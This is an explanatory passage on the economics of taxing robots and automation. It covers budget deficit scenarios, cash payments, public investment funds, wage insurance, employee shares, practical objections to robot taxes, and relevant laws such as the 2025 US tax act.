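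In the main scenario, machines take over another 5 per cent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 per cent in public services, and the economy grows by about 12 per cent. The budget deficit grows by nearly 1 per cent of national income if governments expand services in line with demand, and shrinks by 1.5 per cent if they keep services at today's level. Services can grow by 7.3 per cent without increasing the deficit, but demand for them grows by 11.3 per cent.

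General-purpose robots could speed up automation in hospitals and care homes, but the government deficit might still grow. It grows even when automation is as fast in public services as in the private sector, because the government loses the tax paid by the nurses and carers whom machines replace. Technology that makes staff more productive instead of replacing them can reduce the deficit if it raises productivity more in public services than in the private sector.

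If foreign investors own the additional machines, the deficit grows even when governments keep services at today's level. The profits go abroad, where the country's consumption tax doesn't apply to them and its capital tax often doesn't either.

These results partly support Gates's worry, but they don't show that a robot tax is the right response. Governments could also narrow the gap between taxes on labour and capital, or tax consumption more.

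### Cash, shares and wage insurance

Governments can pass on the money in several ways, which help different people at different times.

| Policy | Who pays | Who receives | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | Taxpayers | Everyone, or everyone on a low income | As soon as payments start |
| Public investment fund | Taxpayers, or companies that hand over shares | All citizens | After the fund has grown |
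| Employee shares | The company's other owners | Its current staff, and former staff who keep their shares | When the company pays dividends or staff sell |
| Wage insurance | Taxpayers or insured workers | Displaced workers who take a worse-paid job | For a few years after the job loss |

Wage insurance targets displaced workers most precisely, but it suits task-specific machines better than general-purpose robots. If a worker displaced from a $20-an-hour job takes one that pays $14, replacing half the loss for two years of full-time work costs about $12,000. If a general-purpose robot also cut pay in that second job to $8, the cost would double to $24,000. A worker who found no job would receive nothing, because ordinary wage insurance only tops up a wage.

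People receive cash payments whether or not they find work, but each person gets little, and the payments require taxes every year. Atolia, Holland and Kreamer, in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, model how workers would vote on such payments. The workers would choose a partial basic income and, in the long run, tax capital more heavily than labour to fund it.

A public fund must be large to pay much. At a 4 per cent return, paying each adult $1,000 a year takes $25,000 per adult, or $250 billion in a country with 10 million adults. Korinek and Lockwood therefore want governments to start buying shares before labour income falls. They see the fund as a kind of insurance, since it would earn most if AI transformed the economy and taxes on wages could no longer support the budget. They also discuss giving people shares directly, which they call Universal Basic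 Capital, and "windfall clauses", in which AI companies promise to share any exceptional profits.

A fund that bought only robot makers' shares could miss the gains, because competition might force those companies to pass the savings on to employers or their customers. A fund that owned shares in companies across the whole economy would be safer, though share prices may already reflect some of the expected profits by the time it buys.

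Employee shares benefit fewer people. In France, firms that adopted robots grew while their competitors cut jobs, so giving shares to the adopters' staff would not have helped the people who lost work at the competitors. Employees who own shares in their own company also risk losing their job and their savings at the same time.

### Practical objections

A robot tax needs a definition of a robot. A welding arm clearly counts, but a self-checkout or a payroll program can also displace workers. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) objects to a flat charge per machine because it ignores whether the machine replaces workers or helps them. A flat charge would also distort the choice of machine. If six humanoids do the work of one industrial robot, a charge of $1,000 per robot costs $6,000 for the humanoids and $1,000 for the industrial robot.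 Charging a percentage of the purchase price would avoid most of this distortion.

Syed and colleagues propose recording what each machine does, estimating its contribution to output and charging its owner more if it displaces people. The money would pay for lower taxes on wages and a public fund that pays dividends and insures displaced workers' earnings. Nobody has tried this, and the estimates would be hardest for versatile robots. A robot that replaces a cleaner in the morning and helps a nurse lift patients in the afternoon would need two rates on the same day. A general tax on profits or consumption avoids this problem, but it can't specifically discourage displacement.

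Another objection to taxing robots is that firms will move abroad. A tax on factory robots raises costs for exporters, and if a plant closes, the country loses the plant's remaining jobs as well as the tax revenue. Consumption taxes are harder to escape because they usually apply where the customer lives, including to imports. Land taxes are also harder to escape.

A tax could also slow adoption where employers can't find enough workers. A Japanese nursing home that can fill only 34 of its 40 posts displaces nobody if it buys a robot to cover the other six, but it would still pay the tax. The government could exempt such employers, but it would have to check that they couldn't fill the posts at a higher wage. Helping displaced workers directly avoids the need for this check, because an employer that displaces nobody leaves no workers to claim help.

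### Laws and proposals

Governments have so far taxed automation only in limited ways, and the examples here all date from before 2025. Beraja and Zorzi note that South Korea reduced its tax credits for investment in automation, Nevada introduced a tax on autonomous vehicles, and Geneva's cantonal parliament proposed taxing automated cashiers. According to Dizikes, European Union policymakers considered a robot tax but did not enact one.

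The United States has since made machines cheaper to buy. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which became law in July 2025, permanently lets companies deduct the full cost of most new equipment, including robots, in the first year. At a 21 per cent corporate tax rate and 5 per cent interest, deducting the cost of a $200,000 robot in the first year is worth about $3,800 more than spreading the deduction evenly over five years. That saving would cancel almost half of a 4.28 per cent robot tax.

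Letting companies deduct the full cost of a robot immediately doesn't necessarily subsidise it. Korinek and Lockwood explain that if companies can't also deduct interest, the tax falls only on rents, as economists generally recommend. But American companies can deduct interest within limits, so the system may subsidise robots bought with borrowed money.

In October 2025, Bernie Sanders's staff on the Senate committee responsible for labour published a report that recommended a robot tax on large companies and a 32-hour week with no loss of pay.

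The 2025 Act also moves slightly towards Universal Basic Capital. It offers $1,000 to every American child born from 2025 to 2028, in an account invested in a broad range of American companies. At a return of 5 per cent after inflation, the deposit would be worth about $2,400 when the child turns 18. The programme gives nothing to workers whom robots displace before then, unless they have a child born from 2025 to 2028.
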